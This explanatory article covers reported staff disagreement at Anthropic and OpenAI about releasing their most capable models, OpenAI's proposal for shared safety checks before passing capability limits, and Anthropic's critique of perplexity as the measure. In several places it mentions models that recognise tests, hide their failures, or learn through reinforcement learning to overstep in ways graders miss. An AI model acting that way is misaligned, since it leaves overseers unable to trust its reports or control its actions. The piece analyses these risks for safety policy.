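On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, the report drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Some wanted to pause training, while others thought the problem could be fixed and that people could keep control even if the models became much more capable.

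Interviews can show that employees disagree, but not how many are on each side or which side is right. The companies have published no test results that would settle the question. People who think the problem is fixable could cite a failure rate that falls with each new fix, measured on tests the model can't recognise as tests. Those who want to stop could cite a failure rate that has stopped falling, or signs that the model hides its failures. If the models recognise tests as well as Selsam and others fear, a low failure rate alone would not reassure those who want to stop.

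Staff also debated whether to keep the most capable models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to speed up training or release until the company was confident enough in its models' safety and in human control.

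On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal directly addresses the risk that a company holding back alone will fall behind its rivals, but it does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

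OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

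That last point is important for agents, because reinforcement learning can reward overstepping that graders miss. Perplexity could help developers decide when to run a safety check, but it can't replace the check, because two models could predict text equally well while one reported its failures and the other concealed them.
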